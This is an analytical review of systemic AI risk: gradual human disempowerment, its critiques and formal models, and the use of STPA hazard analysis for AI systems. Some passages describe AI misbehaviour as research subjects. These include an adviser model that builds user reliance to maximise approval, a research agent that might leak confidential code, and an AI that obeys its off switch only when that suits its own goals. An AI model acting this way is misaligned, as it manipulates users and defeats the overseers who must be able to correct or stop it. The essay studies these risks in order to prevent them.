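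Hammond and colleagues, citing Lazar and Nelson, call many of these risks inherently sociotechnical, but most of the research they propose is technical. Of the 40 research directions they list across the failure modes and risk factors, only four mention governance, regulation, institutions or sociotechnical defences in their titles. The others include simulations, theories of emergent goals and secure protocols for agents. Hammond and colleagues discuss governance separately, including legal liability, documentation and restrictions on deployment, so they do not expect engineers to manage these risks alone.

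*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Nenad Tomašev and co-authors at Google DeepMind released in late 2025, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. Safety researchers have usually pictured AGI as one very capable system. Tomašev and his co-authors argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that combine their skills, in which case tests of individual agents could miss it. They propose running agents inside controlled virtual markets with transaction rules, auditable records, and reputations that agents can lose. They are trying to design the structure in which agents interact, as Critch had urged, and their proposal too is mainly engineering. Agents would often work faster and more cheaply outside such a market, so somebody would have to persuade or compel companies to keep them in it.

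## The gradual disempowerment argument

In Critch's Production Web, companies automate until the economy no longer serves people. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, later extended that concern to culture and the state with five other researchers in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). By *gradual disempowerment* they mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step. They argued that people could permanently lose control of their future this way, without any sudden jump in AI abilities and without any machine seizing power. They released a longer version of the paper in January 2025 and published the shorter one that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. ARCHES treated economic displacement and enfeeblement as conditions that make a deadly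 deployment more likely, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that displacement could itself become the catastrophe.

They make six claims:

1. The economy, culture and states serve people fairly well today, although nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned with their wishes in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting, and because the systems depend on human work and thought.
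3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, people will lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If misalignment keeps growing, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

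The first five claims are premises that support the sixth but do not prove it. The third claim is only that results *might* drift, and no premise establishes that the drift would be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. They point out that people who hand tasks to machines are not permanently disempowered while they can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement. If disempowerment did become permanent, the most likely reason would be that people had to reverse the process with the same votes, wages and institutions that it had weakened.

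### Explicit and implicit alignment

People influence a large system *explicitly* when they act deliberately to change it, for example by voting or refusing to buy something. Their influence is *implicit* when the system cannot run without them, so the people in charge have to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

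Suppose a port employs 5,000 dockworkers in a town of 20,000 people. The company needs workers who are healthy and can get to work, so it supports the local clinic and lobbies for a better bus service without anyone having to persuade its directors to care about public health. Then the company buys automated cranes and self-driving lorries, and keeps only 200 staff. Supporting the clinic now costs it money and brings it no benefit, and the land under the dockworkers' houses would be more useful to the company as a container yard.

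Wages also give people influence as customers. Firms made bread, football shirts and family cars because dockworkers could pay for them. With less to spend, dockworkers have less influence on what firms make, and more of the economy consists of companies supplying one another. Workers replaced by earlier machines moved to jobs that machines could not do, but AI could eventually do nearly all of those jobs too. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of disempowerment in real conversations, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants rather than with AI working alone.

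Culture has also depended on people, because until recently a song, a rumour or a political creed spread only if people remembered it and passed it on. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to lose followers, though often slowly and after much suffering. AI systems can now write the material, select who sees it and act as companions to the people who consume it. If a town's radio station switches to machine-made programmes, those that hold listeners' attention can multiply whether or not they benefit the listeners.

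A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Suppose a town council that used to rely on dockworkers' taxes now relies on a levy on the port. Elections continue, but the council loses little revenue if it angers residents and might lose most of it if it angers the port's operator. A national government with automated offices and police would also have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

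Each of these changes makes the others worse. The port can spend its profits on lobbying, and the council has a reason to approve more automation because it needs the levy. Residents with less money cannot easily fund a newspaper or an opposing campaign. If they get their news and advice from systems the port pays for, fewer may see a reason to campaign. With fewer critics, the council can then relax the rules for both the port and the radio station. AI could add to the pressure in the way the fourth claim describes. The port's managers may always have had a financial reason to dump waste wherever the law allowed, and an AI system could find many more such places than they did.

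### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, although they may be richer than before. A port town's residents might have better medicine and more leisure than its dockworkers ever had, but no say in what happens to the harbour. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, for instance because automated industry outbids them for land, energy and water. Relative disempowerment could become absolute without anyone deciding to harm people, if the automated part of the economy kept growing and the supply of land did not.

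Labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP in the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A simple example based on this figure, not a forecast, illustrates how income and influence might separate. In an economy that produces 100 units a year, workers would receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If automation cut labour's share to 20 per cent, with output unchanged and no redistribution, workers would lose two thirds of their income. If the government restored half the loss by taxing owners, it would take 20 of their 80 units, a tax of 25 per cent, and workers would end up with 40.

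| Situation | Wages | Transfers | Workers' total income | Income that depends on their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| After automation, no redistribution | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| After automation, half the loss restored | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The tax doubles workers' income after automation but does not change the last column. A dockworker who wants higher pay can stop loading ships, but a former dockworker who wants a larger transfer has no work to withhold and depends on votes, protest or the government's goodwill. Growth would not remove this dependence. If output tripled to 300 with the same shares, workers would receive 60 in wages and 60 in transfers, together twice their starting income, but they would still earn only a fifth of output by working.

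The starting figure depends on how labour's share is measured. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics series for non-farm businesses, it was about 54 per cent in 2025. Starting from 54 per cent would make the fall smaller but would not affect the point about bargaining.

The last column is only a rough guide to bargaining power. If the port's 200 remaining staff were the only people who could restart the cranes, they could stop the whole harbour, even if their wages were a tiny part of its income. Pensioners have no work to withhold, yet elected governments are usually reluctant to cut their pensions. Votes can therefore protect income that people don't earn by working. It is less clear whether they would still do so in a state that hardly needed its citizens' work.

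States that live on oil income are the closest existing parallel to gradual disempowerment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that these states have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that states living on AI taxes would have just as little. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens receive substantial public benefits but have little political power. Their situation illustrates the argument better than poverty would. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The paper recommends taxing AI use early, while governments still have a reason to care about the people the tax would support. Norway's history partly supports this advice, because its institutions were in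 place before the oil money arrived.

### Would people with loyal AI systems prevent it?

Christiano's objection to the Production Web, that aligned systems would help their owners avoid disaster, applies here too. If everyone had a capable, loyal AI system, people might stop working and still steer society through their AI representatives. The third claim would then be false, because people would not lose influence just because they were no longer needed.

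Defenders of the argument reply that most AI systems will serve organisations rather than individuals, and an organisation's interests can differ from those of everyone in it. They also expect human oversight to be a competitive disadvantage. The boards in Critch's story gave up their meetings to keep pace with faster rivals, and even people with loyal AI systems could face the same pressure unless everyone agreed to slow down.

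But individuals can protect their own power without an agreement with anyone else. A shareholder who learns that a new governance structure would reduce her control has a selfish reason to vote against it, and so do the other shareholders. Some humans would probably keep a great deal of power if loyal AI systems were good and cheap. The objection therefore succeeds against the prediction that *everyone* loses power, provided that researchers solve the alignment of individual systems. It offers much less reassurance to a former dockworker who owns no shares. She could be powerless because a few people own the machines, and that danger calls for different remedies, such as limits on how much AI any one person or company may control.

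In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, because people would voluntarily hand it more and more power. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. For that to happen, holding back would need to have such severe consequences that even powerful people who understand the danger could not do it, and nobody has shown that the consequences would be that severe.

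### Would owners and voters keep control?

A related objection is that automation would not abolish shareholders' legal right to dismiss a board or citizens' legal right to elect a government. Companies today mostly make money for their owners, even though few shareholders know much about how those companies work. A politician could win votes by promising food and housing to people who had lost their jobs. On this view, people could lose their wages but keep their explicit control, so only part of the third claim would be true.

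However, a legal right is of little use if its holder cannot understand the choice she is making. For example, a pension fund that owns part of the port might let its trustees vote on every proposal, but one AI system would write the proposals, another would summarise them, and rejecting any of them would lower that year's returns. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar future for parliaments, in which elections still take place but representatives ratify recommendations whose origins they cannot follow. In this future, governments rush to help industries that are visibly collapsing but overlook the slow decline in people's economic role.

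Sahoo's account, set around 2049, is speculative and does not show that voters would stay quiet as their living standards fell. Legal control seems a fairly good defence against absolute disempowerment, because people notice when they are cold or hungry. It is weaker against relative disempowerment, because people might still be comfortable.

### Are the starting point and the mechanism right?

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, disputes the first claim. It argues that American institutions were failing people well before modern AI. It cites a rise in the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy, from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. It also cites a study of 1,779 policy issues by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that when most citizens disagree with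 economic elites or organised interests, they generally lose.

This does not refute the modest form of the first claim. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not consider present systems just or fully satisfactory, and their argument requires only that these systems be aligned enough for AI to erode that alignment. The evidence weakens the second claim more. If majorities lose so often in a country that still depends on their work, then being needed may protect people less than Kulveit and colleagues assume. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them brutally. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withdraw their cooperation without suffering too much for it.

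Other critics complain that the argument has no concrete mechanism. They want an account in which every step seems plausible and power ends up with no human at all, rather than with shareholders or a dictator. Chin (2025) supplies some of the missing detail in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which sketches a path from displaced labour to lost autonomy as part of a wider attempt to trace AI risks from hazard to harm. But sketching the steps does not show that one leads to another, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link needs its own argument.

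The complaint is fair, and it affects the third and fifth claims most. The oil states are evidence for only one link, between a government's sources of income and its treatment of citizens, and Norway shows that this link can fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain how losses in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another, but they do not measure how strong this effect would be. Human influence might fall somewhat and then settle if the effect is weak, but a small loss could keep growing if it is strong.

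### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would slide towards disempowerment without resisting. He accepts that feedback between different parts of society matters, but argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

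AI could set people whose livelihoods depend on it against people it has displaced. The displaced might be better organised than the Luddites, since many would be skilled professionals. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control deployment more tightly. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology exists.

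He disputes the step from the first five claims to the sixth. He gives good reason to doubt that the drift would be smooth and look the same everywhere, but less reason to doubt that it would end in disempowerment. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. Screenwriters could pressure studios because the studios needed their scripts. This kind of resistance works best while the people resisting are still hard to replace, so it offers less protection the longer they wait.

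Jedlička makes the same criticism of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a very capable AI. An accumulative catastrophe occurs when many less severe harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. In his summary of her scenario, these harms include manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, the erosion of trust, economic instability and rights violations. They slowly converge and eventually set off a chain of events that leads to permanent societal collapse.

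Both accounts describe gradual failure, but of different kinds. In Kasirzadeh's account, society becomes fragile and then breaks. In the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, output may rise and institutions may run efficiently while people lose their influence over them. Suppose a cyberattack shuts the automated port for a month. On Kasirzadeh's account, the attack matters because it leaves the town less able to recover from the next shock. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, it might even help the residents, if the company had to rehire dockworkers. Gradual disempowerment might proceed fastest when everything worked, so someone who counted only incidents could miss it altogether.

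### What the formal models derive and assume

Formal work from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that humans receive. Let *A* be the share of work done by AGI, *w* the human wage and *v* the AGI wage, which goes to whoever controls the AGI. Human economic power is then

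P = w(1 − A) / [w(1 − A) + vA].

When AGI does all the work, *A* is 1 and *P* is zero whatever the wages are, so the end point follows from the definition. The model also assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AGI does more of the work, w = w₀e^(−λA), where w₀ is the starting wage and λ sets how steeply they fall. If λ is 2, for example, wages fall to 37 per cent of their starting level when AGI does half the work. The equation expresses the worry clearly but is not independent evidence for it. It also includes only labour income, so a former worker who lived well on shares in AI companies would have no economic power by this measure.

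Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, derives more, but about one person and one AI adviser. The adviser can only send messages, and the person is free to ignore them. Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05 (values chosen here only to illustrate the rule), someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10 per cent of the time after one message and 18.5 per cent after two. If the messages continue, the figure approaches two thirds. Oberman compares this to a driver who stops checking an app's directions because they are usually right, and after a year can no longer find the way alone.

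If the adviser's reward is the user's approval in each round, it can gain more approval later by making the user reliant on it. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best policy never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions, so a developer who tested only short sessions would miss the problem. Measuring the adviser's influence once, at deployment, gives no useful limit on how much control the user could lose. A cap on influence that the adviser cannot change does limit that loss, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure restores control the user has already lost.

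The results depend on an update rule in which some messages build reliance. The proof that greater reliance means less power also requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done, and that when the person ignores the advice, their choices do not draw on anything in it. The model therefore leaves out someone who hears "turn left", guesses there is traffic ahead and plans a better route. It also leaves out changes in what people want. Oberman gives a precise account of how an individual could lose control while remaining free to say no, which makes the third claim more credible. The fifth claim is about companies, cultures and governments acting on one another, and the model includes none of these.

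### Detecting and stopping it

A society could lose influence without any single alarming event, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several indicators. The economic indicators are labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The cultural indicators are how much widely consumed material comes mainly from AI and how common close relationships with AI become. The political indicators include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law.

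None of these indicators directly measures human influence. Labour's share of income can fall because of trade or monopoly, and laws can be incomprehensible even when humans write them. A film written by AI might still give its audience exactly what it wants. Tracking the indicators over many years and comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds would be more informative than using a single threshold.

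*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for armed forces. It says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and that long-term studies or methods like time-series forecasting might then detect it before the worst effects. An army could record how often commanders overrule an AI system's recommendations, but a falling rate might mean that commanders had stopped thinking or that the recommendations had improved. Regular exercises with the system switched off would help distinguish these by showing whether the commanders could still do the job.

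Another possibility is to measure power itself. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and combines it across people and over time. The measure accounts for people's mistakes, beliefs and social norms. However, it is meant to be something for an AI system to increase, and nobody has turned it into a national statistic. That would require modeling what millions of people could achieve if they tried, which is much harder than collecting data on their wages.

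Kulveit and colleagues discuss possible remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of important decisions, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and research on aligning whole societies rather than single machines. But they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. In its profile of the problem, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours agrees that it is unclear what anyone could do and notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is, but it still wants more people to work on clarifying it. Kulveit and colleagues set similarly basic research priorities, which are to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, find the points beyond which lost influence becomes very hard to recover, and measure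 whether any intervention works.

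## Hazard analysis borrowed from safety engineering

In the gradual disempowerment argument, institutions stop serving people even though nothing in them has broken. Safety engineers have spent decades studying smaller accidents in which nothing broke, in aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants, and have developed methods for finding their causes in advance. Several AI safety researchers have recently applied the main method of this field, known as systems safety, to AI.

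### Why adding up failures is not enough

In a traditional hazard analysis, engineers divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the estimates. Suppose a plant is safe only while its pump, valve and alarm all work, each works 99 per cent of the time, and they fail independently. All three work at once about 97 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). Adding a second, independent alarm raises the figure to about 98 per cent.

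The *STPA Handbook* (Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) lists conditions that this arithmetic depends on. The components must work independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. There must be no feedback loops, and engineers must be able to examine the interactions two at a time. Older electromechanical machines met these conditions well enough, but systems full of software and people often don't. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

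Better estimates would not help with accidents in which no component fails. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a car hire company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Tests on land would have found nothing wrong with the cars, but when they travelled on the state's ferries, the device disabled them as designed, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks could remove the cars.

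### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson proposed an alternative account of accidents in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe while its behaviour stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when the system's controls do not enforce those constraints.

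In STAMP, a *controller* can be a person, a program or an organisation. It takes *control actions* that affect a process and gets *feedback* about the results. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of what is going on. A pilot who wrongly thinks the plane has landed may do something that would be sensible on the ground but is disastrous in the air. Controllers usually form a hierarchy, in which a regulator constrains a company, which constrains its managers, who constrain the people operating the equipment.

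In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) uses the model to explain a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. As designed, a protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this trapped the gas. The operators had not been trained to start up the plant. They assumed the alarms were normal and added heat because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly.

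Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Government inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right written procedures. An investigator looking for a broken part would have found that nothing broke before the reactor burst. Using STAMP, she would also examine the training, the catalyst and the inspections.

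STAMP is a set of assumptions about accidents, and an analyst could describe almost any accident as inadequate control after it happened. The model is useful only if it helps people find dangers they would otherwise miss.

### The four steps of STPA in a hospital

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for looking for hazards before they cause an accident. Analysts can start it while a design is still a rough idea and repeat it as the design changes.

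In a hypothetical emergency department, patients describe their symptoms on a tablet, and a nurse measures their temperature, pulse and blood pressure. An AI triage assistant uses this information to suggest how urgently each patient needs a doctor, and the nurse accepts or changes the suggestion.

**Step 1 is to identify losses and hazards.** A *loss* is any harm to something stakeholders value, if they consider that harm unacceptable. The hospital might list a patient's death or injury, a leak of medical records, and longer waits for some groups than for equally ill patients in other groups. A *hazard* is a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The main hazard here is that a seriously ill patient waits longer than is safe.

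The hazard is that a seriously ill patient does not see a doctor in time. "The model misjudges a patient" would be a poor choice of hazard because it is only one possible cause, and analysts who started there would tend to look for problems inside the model. From the real hazard, they can derive the constraint that seriously ill patients must see a doctor in time, and add that staff must notice and act if someone has waited too long.

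In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the process. The assistant sends suggestions to the nurse, the nurse puts patients on an urgent or an ordinary list, and doctors call patients from the lists. Hospital managers decide staffing and set targets, and the supplier updates the model. Feedback flows the other way. The nurse sees patients when they arrive, managers see average waiting times, and the supplier sees how often nurses reject a suggestion. The diagram also shows that nobody has arranged to take new measurements from patients already in the waiting room.

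**Step 3 is to identify unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows each one for a single action, putting a patient on the urgent list.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A seriously ill patient stays on the ordinary list |
| Taking it creates a hazard | The nurse adds several people with minor injuries, and a man having a heart attack waits behind them |
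| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse adds a patient only after she has collapsed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse removes a patient when his pain eases, before a doctor has seen him |

The analysts ask the same questions about every other control action, including those of the managers and the supplier. They don't yet ask why an action would happen or whether a safeguard would catch it.

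**Step 4: loss scenarios.** Now they look for reasons why, for example, a seriously ill patient would stay on the ordinary list. In one scenario, a man arrives at ten o'clock with a mild fever and normal blood pressure. The assistant suggests that he can wait, and the nurse rightly agrees. By half past eleven he has sepsis and his blood pressure is falling. The assistant reassesses a patient only when somebody enters new measurements, as the supplier specified. But its screen refreshes every minute, so the nurse thinks it is monitoring the waiting room. She has stopped walking round the room every half hour, as she used to, and nobody measures the man's blood pressure again.

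Testing the model alone would miss this hazard. A tester would compare the ten o'clock suggestion with the man's condition at ten o'clock, and the assistant would pass. Even a model that never made a mistake would leave him in the same danger, which comes from the nurse's wrong process model and the missing feedback. The hospital could display the time of each patient's last measurement, sound an alarm when it is too old, and assign a specific person to take new ones.

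The fourth step also covers control actions that are correct but have no effect. For example, the nurse might put a patient on the urgent list when every treatment room is full. The analysts could then ask why nobody had warned the managers, who might know only that the average wait seemed acceptable.

### Three applications to AI

Researchers in the Netherlands were developing a real system much like the triage assistant, a statistical model to warn doctors that a premature baby might have sepsis. Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon (2024) analysed it using STPA in *From Silos to Systems*. They pointed out that an audit could find the model's accuracy and fairness acceptable while a doctor who misread or overtrusted its alerts still misdiagnosed a baby. The diagram helps analysts trace such a harm to its source. The model team might never have told the data team about a gap in the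 data, the training might have been poor, the doctor might not have understood the alert, or several of these might have combined.

They analysed two more systems: a program in Canada that learns to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin program, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. The work produced nine control diagrams and an adapted version of STPA called PHASE.

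Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps worked for AI with some changes. An AI component's place in the diagram can vary. If a doctor is free to ignore an alert, the software supports her decision, but if the hospital requires her to follow it, the software in effect controls her. They also added a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a system can do while the safeguards stay the same.

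General-purpose AI was harder to analyse. People can use an image generator for almost anything, so "use of the platform" was too vague a boundary for deciding which hazards anyone could control. Rismani and colleagues instead drew the boundary around making and publishing a particular kind of output, such as a storyboard. A hospital could draw a similar boundary around its use of a triage assistant, but the underlying language model's developer could not draw a separate diagram for every hospital, school and law firm that used the model. STPA seems best suited to particular deployments, and a developer would have to choose which to analyse.

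*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Simon Mylius, 2025) is about the safety of the most advanced models. It considers an AI company that uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, and examines the danger that the agent might send confidential code outside the company. Other researchers had already sketched a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) for this situation.

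Mylius mapped the people, teams and software involved, listed unsafe control actions, and worked out loss scenarios for four of them. Some of the causes he found were technical, including an ordinary software bug. He also found two organisational causes that nobody could discover by testing the agent: security staff might lack the authority to shut it down if research managers objected, and pressure to finish a project might make people reluctant to stop it.

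Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured discussions may miss. His study supports that modest claim but does not show how much better STPA is. The earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was not a demanding test. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

His evidence that companies could afford STPA comes from a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. According to the pilot's report, doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI. It suggests that a software company can use the method cheaply, but a service outage is much easier to recognise than an AI agent that is hiding what it does.

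Steve Barrett, Anna Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, asked more generally how people might lose control of AI. They studied the simplest possible control loop, in which a person supervises a process containing an AI system, and asked how an advanced AI might cause each part of the loop to go wrong. The AI might act faster than the supervisor could follow, or know much more than she did. It might be so valuable that her organisation depended on it. Regulators might not have decided what limits she should enforce. In one scenario, the AI has goals that its designers did not intend, and it obeys the off switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals.

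The result is a set of tables that other analysts can use as prompts during the fourth step of STPA. Someone worried about an off switch can look up what might stop it from working. A regulator can start from a property of AI, such as speed, and look up the problems it might cause. Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats.

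They hoped to provide a common way to discuss everything from an AI's sudden escape to gradual disempowerment, but have covered only a small part of that range. They left out groups of AI agents, AI that helps the supervisor, systems that change their own training, and the layers of management and regulation above the person in charge. These omissions include the situations that most concerned Critch and Krueger in ARCHES and the theorists of gradual disempowerment. The loop also has an identifiable controller, whereas nobody in the Production Web can steer the whole economy.

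Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than its supervisors. They compare the problem to that of a chief executive, who controls an organisation that collectively knows much more than she does. The comparison is only partly encouraging because, as they note, AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. Even if analysts found no workable way to control a proposed system, that result would be useful because it would be a reason not to build it.

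### How the tradition reached AI safety

AI safety researchers were advised to learn from systems safety before they began using its methods. ARCHES recommended in 2020 that AI researchers learn from organisations that run nuclear plants and aircraft carriers. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika went further in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which introduced ideas from hazard analysis and systems safety to researchers concerned about existential risk. The paper discussed safety culture and competitive pressure as well as flaws in models, and included a worksheet for explaining how a technical project might reduce existential risk. It was a guide to choosing and justifying research, and did not include a full hazard analysis of a particular AI system.

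Proposals to use STPA itself came later. Mylius cites Dobbe (2022), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett (2023), and Heidy Khlaaf (2023). Google DeepMind's three-layer evaluation framework also draws on systems safety, but it organises evaluations and is not an STPA. The most detailed applications of STPA to AI date only from 2024 and 2025.

AI companies have been slower to adopt such methods. Mylius reports that their published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Safety cases have attracted more interest, and OpenAI published a statement on them in September 2026. But a company can write a safety case without doing an STPA, and the two practices may conflict.

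Leveson distrusts safety arguments that come late in a project, when redesign is so expensive that everyone wants to hear that the system is safe. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review criticized the safety work for concentrating on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangerous features. Mylius would use STPA to prevent this. Analysts would list the ways a system could cause harm, then check whether the safety case covers each one. His proposal is sensible as long as the analysts are free to report any gaps they find.

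### Is official AI safety stuck in technical terms?

In February 2025, Dobbe (2025), who researches sociotechnical AI systems at Delft University of Technology, made a broader complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He objected that the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts and published the week before, concentrated on technical ways of reducing risk. He argued that technical terms alone cannot properly describe either AI or safety, and that the field confuses safety with the reliability of models. The Mars lander illustrates the difference, because its software reliably did what its specification required.

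He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since engineers can design safety only into a whole system. His point is stronger as a warning about guarantees, because a developer who doesn't know how a hospital will use its model cannot promise that patients will be safe. It goes too far if it means that nothing about a general-purpose model can make it safer, since a developer can remove a dangerous ability from a model and every system built on it may benefit.

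Dobbe acknowledges that the report already contained part of his argument. The report named systems safety as a promising approach, explained how competition leads companies to neglect risk management, and warned that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. He complains that the executive summary left out the recommendation of systems safety. His charge is therefore a fair criticism of the report's emphasis, but the experts had not overlooked the problem.

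The original charge is harder to sustain against the 2026 edition of the report, which has a chapter on building societal resilience alongside its chapters on risk management practices and technical safeguards. "Stuck" no longer seems the right word for a report that covers both social and technical measures. Dobbe would probably still not be satisfied, because he wants the two designed together, not placed side by side.

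### How far to trust the results

Barrett and colleagues point out that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee that it has found every danger. The four questions in the third step make analysts less likely to overlook a control action that is in the diagram, but don't help them find one they left out. The fourth step is even more open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This suggests that the original procedure did not reliably produce complete lists.

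There is also little good evidence on how STPA compares with other methods. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas claimed that in every comparison STPA had found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They invented STPA, so this claim needs independent support. In 2026 Leveson was more cautious about comparisons with HAZOP, an older method in which a team considers what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions departed from the plan. She wrote that very few were scientific and that the published ones had weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses would put STPA at a disadvantage, since experienced HAZOP teams had often been compared with beginners at STPA.

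The comparison she considers best involved a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team analysed the plant before it began operating, and a fire later broke out there. An expert STPA team then analysed it without knowing about the fire. The HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that contributed to the fire. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. The study shows that a thorough conventional analysis can overlook an important flaw. However, one plant cannot show how often STPA would do better, and a fertiliser plant is very different from a language model. None of the three AI studies compared STPA with another method on the same system.

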